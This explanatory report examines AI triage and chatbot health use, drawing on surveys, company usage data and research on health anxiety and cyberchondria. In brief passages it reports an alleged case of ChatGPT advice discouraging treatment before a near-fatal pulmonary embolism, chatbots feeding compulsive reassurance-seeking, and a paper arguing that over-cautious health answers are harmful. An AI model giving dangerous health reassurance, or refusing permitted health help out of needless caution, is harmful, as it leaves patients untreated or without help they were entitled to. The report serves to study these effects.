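Ragu Rajan, a GP at the practice, said the tool had given doctors back time to use their judgement. But Lynn Woolsey, chief nursing officer of the Royal College of Nursing, warned of "overly optimistic assessments" of what AI will do for productivity and said that staff could face extra work correcting flawed output, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026). In a Health Foundation survey that Pulse Today cites, 49% of the public were willing to use the tool, so practices may have to run both the app and a busy telephone line for years.

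### Moving work, speeding it up and removing it

Patients may prefer to send a request through an app instead of phoning, and staff can deal with it at a quieter time of day, but somebody still has to answer it. Triage can also change who does the work. Nurse triage moved work from doctors to nurses, and a long online form moves some of it to patients, who type out the history that a GP would otherwise have taken.

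Speeding up clinicians' work is a more direct gain. In western China, a chatbot's report shortened specialists' consultations. If an AI summary let GPs handle each form in two minutes instead of four, their total time in the model by Salisbury and colleagues would fall from 1,130 minutes to 930, still 3% more than in the conventional practice. The saving would be smaller if the summaries were unreliable and GPs had to ring patients to check them.

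Online triage removes work only when no one has to deal with the request. The Finnish service comes close to this for urinary tract infections, since patients can arrange a prescription through the symptom checker. The time saved depends on which requests the software handles. If the software in the model dealt with 20 requests that a GP would have settled with a single message, it would save 80 minutes. If those 20 patients would each have needed a nine-minute visit as well, it would save 260 minutes, and total GP time would fall below that of the conventional practice. But the simple requests that are safest to automate also take GPs the least time.

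Some patients whom the app directs elsewhere may also return to the practice. A patient sent to a pharmacist with a sore throat on Monday might ask for a GP on Thursday because it is no better. The ESTEEM trial followed patients for 28 days, so it would have counted that second request, but measuring the length of Monday morning's phone queue would miss it.

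## Surveys and usage records: skipped visits and second opinions

If someone asks ChatGPT about a sore throat and doesn't contact their GP practice, the practice has no record of it. Surveys can reach these people, and chatbot companies know what they typed.

Most people who use AI for health information use general chatbots or search engines. *West Health-Gallup's Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* reports that 61% of Americans who had recently used AI for health used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, 55% used AI answers within a web search and only 4% used a symptom checker such as Ada or Buoy. In an earlier poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 17% of adults said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month. The share had risen to 29% by May 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for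 health*.

### The 14% and the 14 million

Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits that works on the cost of health care, surveyed 5,660 US adults between October and December 2025. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 25% had used AI for health information or advice. Of recent users, 14%, or about 14 million adults by their estimate, had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of the information or advice they got from AI.

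Those numbers are inconsistent. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts the 25% at 66 million people, and 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million.

The 14% is a share of a larger group than the 25%. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 2,407 people, or 43% of the sample, answered the question about skipped visits. Answers on specific topics suggest a group of similar size. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* shows that 23% of all adults had asked AI about physical symptoms in the past 30 days, while Raynes and Maese give 58% for recent users. Together, these figures imply that recent users make up about 40% of adults (0.23 / 0.58), or roughly 105 million people. 14% of that group is just under 15 million, which is close to Gallup's figure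 given the rounding.

Presumably many people answer no to a general question about "health information or advice" but yes to a later one that mentions nutrition or the side effects of a drug. Either way, about 5% of all American adults reported skipping a visit in a month.

West Health also says that 84% of recent users still saw a provider, but it probably misread the answer "no". Gallup asked whether there had been a time when people did not see a provider they otherwise would have seen. Someone who had asked about protein in lentils and had no visit in mind would also have said no. In the older American estimates by Green and colleagues, only about 22% of people visited a doctor's office in an average month.

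At the rate in the same estimates, the 14 million equals about a quarter of the adults who would visit a doctor's office in a month. A drop of that size should be visible in insurance claims, unless people postponed many of the visits, would have stayed at home anyway, or made other visits because of AI.

To answer Gallup's question, people have to judge what they would have done without the tool. Someone who cancelled an appointment after reading a chatbot's reply can do that fairly well, but someone who had only thought about going is guessing, since many people who consider seeking care never go. A visit that took place after the 30-day window also counts as skipped.

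The question covers visits skipped because of AI, but not extra visits prompted by it. If another 14% of recent users had each made one extra visit, and those who skipped visits had each missed one, the total would be unchanged. The closest figure for extra visits is the 22% who told Gallup that AI had at some point helped them catch a health problem earlier. Catching a problem often involves a clinician, but AI may have only made the visit happen sooner.

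Another 19% said AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure. Patients can't easily know whether a test they never had was unnecessary, and they may not notice when a chatbot has led them to ask for one. In the Sichuan trial, offering a chatbot led to more tests.

The 14% also doesn't separate harmless omissions from dangerous ones, since a person who skipped an appointment for a cold would give Gallup the same answer as someone who skipped one for a life-threatening condition. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment before a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

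### No follow-up and avoided visits

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice. Of all adults, 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 42% of those who asked about physical health and 58% of those who asked about mental health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. These two groups had 407 and 234 people, so the margins of error are about 6 and 8 percentage points, respectively.

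The 42% overstates how many visits AI prevented, because many of these people would not have made one anyway. KFF found that 19% of adults had used AI to explain test results or diagnoses, and a patient who asks what a cholesterol reading means has usually seen a doctor already. Others had symptoms that they would have ignored or treated at home, as people do with most symptoms. Only 16% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem.

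The 58% who saw a clinician after asking AI about their physical health are no easier to interpret, because KFF's result doesn't show how many of those who asked would have gone anyway. If 65 out of every 100 would have gone without AI, it reduced the number by seven, but if only 50 would have gone, it added eight.

Some young adults who don't see a doctor after asking AI about their health may stay away because they lack access to care, rather than because they used AI. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health, and nearly six in ten of those users (21% of all adults under 30) did not see anyone afterwards. In the same age group, 38% of users said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

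### Cost and access

Across all ages, 19% of KFF's AI health users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI, and 18% gave lack of access. Cost was a major reason for 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Gallup found a similar pattern, with 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 having used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

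Even so, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that upper-income adults were more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots for health, at 48% compared with 28%. The figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

Gallup separated recent users who could not pay for a visit (14%) from those who did not want to pay (27%), and the difference matters for demand. People who could not pay probably would not have seen a doctor anyway, so a chatbot would replace few visits in this group, though it could add some, for example by sending people to an emergency department. People who could pay but preferred not to might well have gone, and a reassuring answer could prevent the visit.

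In Britain, where seeing a GP is free, people have reasons other than cost for turning to chatbots. A poll of 2,093 UK adults for King's College London in March 2026 found that 15% had used a chatbot instead of a medical professional. IET's *One in seven turning to AI chatbots for health advice* lists the main reasons as convenience (46%), curiosity (45%) and uncertainty about whether the problem was serious enough for a GP (39%). A quarter said they were waiting too long for NHS services.

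"Instead of" is used loosely here, since only 23% of those who had used AI for health advice said they decided against seeking professional care because of something a chatbot told them. If the AI users are the same 15%, that is 3% to 4% of UK adults. The 39% who were unsure whether to trouble a GP are also the people a chatbot could most easily sway either way.

### What the companies' records show

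OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages were about health care. About 200 million of its 800 million regular users asked about it each week, and more than 40 million did so each day. These are the company's own counts, in a document that also argues for policies it favours. The counts include questions about insurance, which made up 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week in the United States.

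OpenAI's own survey found that three in five US adults had used AI for their health or health care in the past three months. KFF's figure for a whole year was about half that. Broad wording probably explains part of the gap, and it seems to have a similar effect within Gallup's survey.

OpenAI also says that seven in ten American health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. The hours outside that range make up 62.5% of the day, and people are asleep for much of them, so 70% suggests heavy use in the evening. But people may use ChatGPT heavily in the evening for other things too, and the report gives no figure for other conversations to compare.

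Microsoft published a more detailed breakdown in *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January 2026. About 22% of the conversations were from the United States. A language model sorted them by purpose, using summaries with identifying details removed.

| Purpose | Share of health conversations |
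|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% |
| Research and academic support | 11.6% |
| Symptoms and health concerns | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% |
| Existing conditions and their care | 8.0% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% |
| Finding and arranging care | 3.1% |

Symptoms and existing conditions together make up 18.9%, the paper's "nearly one in five". The share that resembles triage is smaller, since only about a third of the symptom conversations, or 3.6% of all health conversations, concerned new or unexpected symptoms. Others were about long-term symptoms, laboratory results or side effects. The true figure could be higher, because the model classified ambiguous questions, such as what causes a sore throat, as general information, and some of the people asking may have had the symptom.

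The share of conversations about symptoms rises in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed. Some of that rise is probably due to fewer conversations about paperwork and research at those hours. A question at 11 p.m. might replace a call to a nurse, prevent a trip to the emergency department or cause one. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they saw people's questions but not what they did next.

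Copilot's mix also reflects its use at work. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice? (2026)* applied the same categories to 15,555 real ChatGPT conversations from four countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. Roughly a third were questions about symptoms and conditions. Copilot's share would be only about 24%, even without the academic and paperwork conversations. Users also ask about other people's health. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, and one in seven of Copilot's symptom conversations was about someone other than the user.

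### Before, after and instead of a visit

People who use AI before an appointment, after one or instead of one put different loads on a health system. The American surveys include figures for all three.

| Use of AI | Share | Of whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: prefer to do own research before seeing a doctor | 59% | Recent users | West Health |
| Before: to help decide whether to go | 15% | All adults | Kikuchi and colleagues |
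| Before: to prepare for a visit | 9% | All adults | West Health-Gallup |
| After: prefer to do own research after seeing a doctor | 56% | Recent users | West Health |
| After: to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% | All adults | Kikuchi and colleagues |
| Instead: skipped a visit because of AI's advice | 14% | Recent users | Raynes and Maese |

The 59% figure is the share who agreed that a preference for doing their own research first was a reason for using AI. People can have that preference without having an appointment, so the figure doesn't measure how many used AI to prepare for a visit. Nine percent of adults, or a little under a quarter of recent users, had asked AI for help preparing for one.

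Using AI after a visit comes closest to seeking a second opinion, but "researching a diagnosis" could describe both a patient who wants the word "benign" explained and one who thinks the doctor is wrong. Gallup's nearest measure of distrust is the 21% of recent users who turned to AI partly because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. It is also unclear how this use affects visits, since patients might decide not to see a second specialist if the chatbot's answer matches the doctor's, or book an appointment because it differs.

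For *More than Decision Support* (2026), Cao, Ji and colleagues had 25 patients keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks and then interviewed them. Patients used chatbots to understand medical terms and for emotional support, but also to weigh their clinicians' decisions and negotiate over them. The study doesn't show how many patients do this, because the researchers recruited people in order to observe their chatbot use. The findings are consistent with the Sichuan trial, where patients offered a chatbot were less likely to say they would follow the doctor's advice fully.

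One person can use AI in several of these ways. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. She had used AI to understand her laboratory results after seeing an endocrinologist, and she regularly asks a chatbot whether a problem is worth taking time off for. This second use could prevent a visit or prompt one. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told the same reporters that he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI. Better questions can make a visit more useful, though they may also make it longer.

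Patients also ask doctors to check what they have read online. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited through a research website. Consulting a health professional was the most common way to verify information from the internet, chosen by 40 of 132 people. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health, 12 had cross-checked its answer and 30 had followed its advice. The numbers are small, and chatbot use has grown since. Patients who raised the chatbot's answer at an existing appointment would have taken up a few minutes of the doctor's time, while those who booked separately would have added a visit.

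## Health anxiety and repeated checking

Some people who bring a chatbot's answer to a doctor want help understanding it, while others have already asked the chatbot, a search engine and a relative and are still afraid. Critics expect AI triage tools to frighten more people in this way and so lead to more doctor visits.

### Ordinary worry, health anxiety and cyberchondria

Worrying about a symptom is normal. Someone with a sore throat and a fever may think of meningitis, check the warning signs, and forget about it when the fever drops. People with health anxiety worry excessively about being seriously ill, sometimes without any symptoms, and mostly don't believe a doctor who tells them they are well, according to *Relationship between Health-Anxiety and Cyberchondria*. Doctors used to call extreme health anxiety hypochondriasis. The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, replaced that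 term with somatic symptom disorder, for people with physical symptoms, and illness anxiety disorder, for people without them.

Cyberchondria is repeated online searching about health that raises or sustains distress. Vasiliu and Ciobanu (2025), in *Diagnosis and therapeutic challenges in the exploration of cyberchondria*, note that no classification of mental disorders includes it and that researchers have not agreed on a definition. McMullan, Berle and colleagues (2018), in *The relationships between health anxiety, online health information seeking, and cyberchondria*, distinguish it from ordinary searching by its aim, which is to relieve anxiety about a condition rather than to learn about one. Someone who looks up the same headache nine times in one evening and feels worse each time may well have cyberchondria, but a patient who spends an evening reading about a new diabetes diagnosis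 doesn't have it if the reading helps.

### The reassurance cycle

Suppose a woman with a headache worries that she has a brain tumour. She describes the headache to a chatbot, which replies that a tension headache is much more likely. She feels better and learns that checking brings relief. But the chatbot cannot rule out a tumour, and an hour later she wonders whether she should have mentioned that her vision was blurred that morning. Her worry returns, and she asks again.

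Psychologists call repeated checking to relieve health anxiety a safety behaviour. People keep doing it because it eases their worry, a process called negative reinforcement. Each check also prevents them from finding out that the worry would have faded without it.

Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, suggest that people keep checking even when it frightens them because relief is unpredictable. Some searches calm people and others alarm them, so someone frightened by one search can still expect the next to help. In a survey they cite, 40.7% of people said that searching about their health reduced their anxiety and 31.4% said that it increased it. Anxiety may also cause symptoms such as palpitations and a tight chest, which then seem to confirm that something is wrong with the heart.

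Repeated searching is common, but it is not always part of this cycle. Schenkel and colleagues describe the search records of 515 people, in which 78.3% of medical queries contained a symptom that the same person looked up again within two weeks. Many of those people may still have been ill, since a sore throat can last a week.

### What could feed the cycle or break it

A list of possible causes can start the cycle of anxiety and checking if it includes a serious one. People are more likely to click on search results that mention a heart attack or an emergency. *The role of base-rate neglect in cyberchondria and health anxiety* (Nicolai, Moshagen and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which almost 78% of respondents had at least once mistaken the order of search results for the order of likelihood. A symptom checker could correct this mistake by stating how likely each cause is.

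An experiment by Nicolai and colleagues suggests that telling people how common a condition is may not help those who need the information most. The 368 participants judged probabilities from short descriptions of people, some of them patients with either a brain tumour or a tension headache. Participants were also told how common each possibility was in the group the person came from. When this figure came right after the description instead of before it, participants with little health anxiety gave it more weight, but those with elevated health anxiety did not. However, the descriptions were of strangers, and the figures were 30% or 70%. A user with a headache has a far smaller chance of a tumour and might respond differently to "one in several thousand".

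Constant availability may matter more with chatbots than with other tools. ChatGPT will answer the same question repeatedly at any hour, while a friend would probably point out the repetition. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive fears and feel driven to repeat actions that relieve them. The IOCDF (2026), a foundation for people with OCD, gives an example of digital reassurance-seeking in which someone finds creative ways to ask ChatGPT whether they might have spread a virus. The foundation cites a study suggesting that people turn to the internet for reassurance when they feel ashamed or fear being judged, and to other people when they want emotional support.

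Follow-up questions give a chatbot the information it needs, but a question about numbness on one side of the face may also prompt an anxious user to start checking for it. A conversation with a chatbot also has no set end, unlike a session on 111 Online. Schenkel and colleagues report that online forums with experts or fellow patients seemed to ease anxiety, while diagnosis systems seemed to increase it.

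Designers could try to break the cycle by having the tool give one plan with a time limit, name the changes that would justify asking again, and point out when nothing has changed since the last conversation. A trial described by Schenkel and colleagues offers some support for this. An online course of cognitive behavioural therapy taught people with health anxiety to notice how often they searched and to cut down, and their cyberchondria fell more than an active control group's. But those people had signed up for treatment, whereas a user turned away by one chatbot can open another. A tool that treats every repeated question as anxiety will also eventually dismiss someone whose illness is getting worse.

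### How closely searching and health anxiety go together

McMullan and colleagues combined 20 studies with 7,373 participants and found a correlation of 0.34 between health anxiety and online health searching, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Correlations in individual studies ranged from 0.07 to 0.55. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.34 means that about 61% of the more anxious half of the population would also be in the half that searches more, compared with 50% if there were no link. A newer meta-analysis by Wang, Hu and colleagues covered 16 studies with 4,920 participants and found a slightly weaker correlation of 0.28.

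The correlation between health anxiety and cyberchondria is much stronger, at 0.62 in McMullan and colleagues' analysis and 0.63 in Schenkel and colleagues'. Part of this correlation comes from the questionnaires. Most studies use the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, which includes questions about how much distress people feel when they search about their health. Someone who is anxious about illness will score highly on these questions almost by definition, and scores on this part of the scale correlate most strongly with health anxiety.

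These correlations between health anxiety and searching don't show which comes first. Worry may cause searching, searching may cause worry, or illness may cause both. Schenkel and colleagues cite a survey of 992 adults in which people who searched had more health anxiety and more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but only the severity of their physical symptoms predicted searching once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Eighteen of McMullan and colleagues' 20 studies measured everything at one point in time. *Bidirectional links between cyberchondria and health anxiety in Tunisian students* (Guidara, Hadrich and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.325 among 283 students, but it also used a single survey, so it cannot show that the link runs in both directions, as its title suggests.

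Following the same people over time gives better evidence. Schenkel and colleagues describe a study in which Te Poel and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people every two months. Among the 4,564 with lower health anxiety, people who began searching more tended to become more anxious by the next survey, and people who became more anxious tended to search more. Among the 751 with pathological health anxiety, changes in searching and changes in anxiety did not predict each other.

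Schenkel and colleagues conclude that searching may maintain severe health anxiety without increasing it. The smaller group also made an effect harder to detect, and two months is a long interval for studying a cycle that can repeat several times in an evening.

Diary studies can capture those shorter changes. MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, describes a seven-day study in which people with pathological health anxiety answer questions about their searches, mood and symptoms. Such a study could show whether the same person feels relief after one search and fear after the next, as the theory of unpredictable relief requires.

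### Worry before and after a search

The largest before-and-after study found no change in average anxiety. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, gave each of 5,000 American adults one of 48 short cases and asked them to imagine it happening to a close relative. Participants rated how anxious they would be, searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes, and rated their anxiety again. The average rating was 3.3 out of 5 both times. Before searching, participants gave self-care cases an average of 2.6 and emergencies 3.9, so the scale was sensitive enough to separate mild cases from serious ones.

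But nobody in that study was ill. A person reading about an imaginary relative's headache has no pain to monitor and can forget the case when the survey ends. The researchers also didn't measure health anxiety, so they couldn't tell whether some participants became calmer while others became more afraid.

In experiments where people searched for their own symptoms, they worried more afterwards. In *Cyberchondriasis*, Pollklas, Widemann and colleagues asked 79 students in Cologne to name a bodily symptom that concerned them and search for it for five minutes. The students' average concern rose from 2.68 to 3.17 on a six-point scale, which included a question on how likely they were to see a doctor. Of the 32 students whose searches the researchers recorded, only two visited pages that made the symptom seem more serious, such as forum threads where people predicted the worst. The study had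 no comparison group, so the rise could have come from spending five minutes thinking about the symptom.

In *Do Dr. Google and Health Apps Have (Comparable) Side Effects?*, Jungmann, Brand and colleagues (2020) had 147 people, nearly all students, breathe rapidly until they felt symptoms such as dizziness. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to look up the cause on Google, enter the symptoms in a medical app, or wait. Both Google and the app left people with more health anxiety, a worse mood and a stronger feeling that they needed a doctor than waiting did, and the app's effects were no milder than Google's.

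This is the most direct evidence that a symptom checker can cause worry, but the symptoms were harmless and the researchers had just provoked them. Dizziness from rapid breathing soon passes, and participants who waited could notice it fade while the others were still reading about its causes. Someone with a three-day fever cannot get the same reassurance by waiting a few minutes.

Trials in emergency departments have not found this effect, but they compared the groups' anxiety only after patients had seen a clinician, who could have calmed any fear that looking up symptoms had caused. Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019), in *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, randomly assigned 300 patients in Baltimore to search with Google's health features, search without them, or not search. The median change in anxiety was zero in all three groups, but 46% of patients had already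 looked up their symptoms before arriving. Google employees were among the researchers. The Berlin trial of Ada also found no significant difference in anxiety between its groups.

### Chatbots and reassurance

Research on chatbots and repeated checking relies heavily on personal accounts. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) examines 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI. People who post about a problem are more likely to have one, so the posts can show how a chatbot becomes part of a compulsion but not how often this happens. The paper also notes that computing researchers have paid little attention to OCD, which affects more than 2% of people at some point in their lives. A July 2025 search of a major computing library found only nine publications with the disorder's name or abbreviation in the title, and one used "OCD" only as a catchy abbreviation.

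*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) describes a researcher's largely positive experience of using ChatGPT over three years of panic attacks. Its explanations and reassurance often helped with milder symptoms, and the researcher used it alongside medication and help from other people. The same reassurance could be dangerous for someone whose chest pain comes from heart disease. An interviewee in the study stressed that age, existing illnesses and heart risk should be considered before recommending this use of ChatGPT to others.

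That account complicates the theory, since repeated reassurance seems to have helped its author learn to recognise panic. Perhaps an explanation that a person can remember and apply next time has a different effect from a verdict they have to keep asking for. A study could test this by comparing the two kinds of answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Reassurance Seeking in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, psychologist Logan Smith is surveying people to find out whether those with OCD use AI for reassurance and whether that use is linked to more severe symptoms. A link would again not show which leads to the other.

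### No average harm, or harm to a vulnerable group

The unchanged averages in Levine and Mehrotra's study and in the emergency departments could mean that checking symptoms is harmless for most people, but they are also consistent with harm to a few. In a hypothetical example, if 10% of users had high health anxiety and a tool raised their anxiety by 10 points on a 100-point scale while lowering everyone else's by about 1 point, the average would barely change.

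Several findings reviewed by Schenkel and colleagues suggest that anxious people react worse to health information. In one study, about 67% of people with high health anxiety felt more anxious during or after searching, compared with 29% of those with low health anxiety. In an experiment, reading about an invented bacterial disease worried health-anxious people in particular, but only if they trusted the source. In another experiment, 52 students saw either alarming medical pages or general wellness pages. The alarming pages made students more afraid of their own anxiety symptoms, but only if they already found uncertainty hard to bear.

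Other results don't fit a simple division between vulnerable and resilient users. The students in Cologne became more concerned on average, and those with more health anxiety did not react more strongly, although only nine students scored above the cut-off for likely hypochondria. In a laboratory study by Singh and Brown, people searched for a symptom of their own, and some moved from common explanations to serious diseases. Highly anxious people were more likely to do this. When they did, their anxiety rose in 55% of cases and fell in 17%, and the proportions were similar for people with low anxiety. Pollklas and colleagues caution that participants rated their anxiety from memory after the search.

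If Singh and Brown are right, anxious people may suffer more mainly because they find more alarming material, rather than because they react more strongly to each page. Calmer people can avoid that material when they use a search engine, but a chatbot that listed the worst possibilities in every answer would show it to everyone, so it could affect many people outside the anxious minority.

People with high health anxiety may be a majority of symptom checker users. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), which argues that excessive caution in chatbots' health answers is harmful, cites a study by Wetzel and colleagues in which more than half of symptom checker users scored above the clinical cut-off on a health anxiety questionnaire. A score above the cut-off is not a diagnosis, and sick people have good reason to worry about their health. Even so, a sample of the general public could badly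 underestimate how symptom checkers affect their actual users.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure health anxiety first, recruit enough people at both ends of the scale, and randomly assign people within each group to use the tool or not. In the invented example, the tool's effect differs by about 11 points between the two groups. If individual changes in anxiety have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial would need about 160 people in each of its four groups, or 640 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the 640 were instead drawn at random from the same users, only about 64 would have high health anxiety, and about 32 of those would be assigned the tool.

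The participants should also have new symptoms of their own and be at home, where no doctor is about to reassure them. Researchers would need to measure anxiety straight after the session and again over the following days, and count how often people check again. MedPath's *The influence of symptom checkers on decisional certainty and anxiety of users* describes a German study that aims to recruit 2,000 symptom checker users and measure their anxiety before and after use. The study is large enough, but it has no comparison group, and its listed measures include no health anxiety questionnaire that could separate the two kinds of user.

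### Does worry lead to more visits?

Anxious people report using more health care. *Cyberchondria severity and utilization of health services in Polish society* (Kobryn and Duplaga, 2024) surveyed 1,613 Polish internet users in April 2022 about their use of health services over the previous two years. The table gives odds ratios for each extra point on three scales, adjusted for age, sex, chronic disease, unexplained symptoms and disability. A ratio above 1 means people with higher scores used the service more often.

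| Service | Cyberchondria (30–150 points) | Belief that illness is likely (0–42) | Dread of its consequences (0–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Specialist | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Diagnostic procedures | 1.00 (not significant) | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Hospital admission | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.98 (not significant) |
| Emergency services | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.97 (not significant) |

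The ratios for cyberchondria look tiny because each covers a single point on a long scale. Over 20 points, about one standard deviation, a ratio of 1.01 per point becomes 1.22, and 1.02 becomes 1.49. The estimate for family doctors is imprecise, with a margin of error from 1.02 to 1.27 for the same 20 points.

The last column shows that fear can also keep people away from doctors. Among people equally convinced that they might be ill, those who most dreaded the consequences of a serious illness saw doctors less often. A tool that frightens its users could therefore lead some people to see a doctor more and others to see one less, including some who need care.

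Kobryn and Duplaga conclude that cyberchondria "leads to" more use of health care, but their survey cannot establish that. The visits took place before respondents described their searching, so a run of appointments and unexplained test results may have prompted the searches. The analysis adjusted for whether people had a chronic disease, but not for how severe it was. The cyberchondria scale also includes questions about wanting a doctor's reassurance after searching, so people who see doctors often may score higher for that reason alone.

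Other studies provide similar but inconclusive evidence. Schenkel and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.22 between health anxiety and the likelihood of seeing a doctor after a search, and another study in which frequent searching was associated with more visits mainly among anxious people. People who searched repeatedly also reported less use of mental health care, the kind of care most likely to help with health anxiety.

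Some clinicians describe patients who consult an AI tool, become worried and then seek care. MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* (2026) quotes a Reddit discussion in which an ambulance worker complained about taking people to hospital who "didn't really think they had an emergency" until AI scared them. An emergency doctor in the same discussion didn't mind such visits, but objected to patients who insisted after a reassuring examination that AI had found signs of a brain bleed. A nurse practitioner thought that patients who consult AI today were probably no different from those who consulted WebMD 20 years ago. These accounts leave out people whom a chatbot calmed enough to stay at home, because clinicians don't see them.

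Each study covers only part of the path from using a symptom checker, through anxiety, to visiting a doctor. Jungmann and colleagues randomly assigned the tool and measured anxiety and the felt need to see a doctor, but not visits. ESSENCE recorded visits and found that fewer people were unsure what to do after using Ada. This does not show that they were less afraid, since a frightening answer can also help someone decide. The Polish survey covered anxiety and visits but did not test any tool.

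A trial like the one outlined above could trace the whole path from using the tool, through anxiety, to seeking care if the researchers also obtained medical records for several months. They would need to study the advice as well as the anxiety, because someone who reads "see a doctor today" and goes may be calmly following the advice, and making the tool less frightening would not prevent that visit. Giving some users the same advice without the list of possible causes would help separate the effect of the fear from the effect of the advice.
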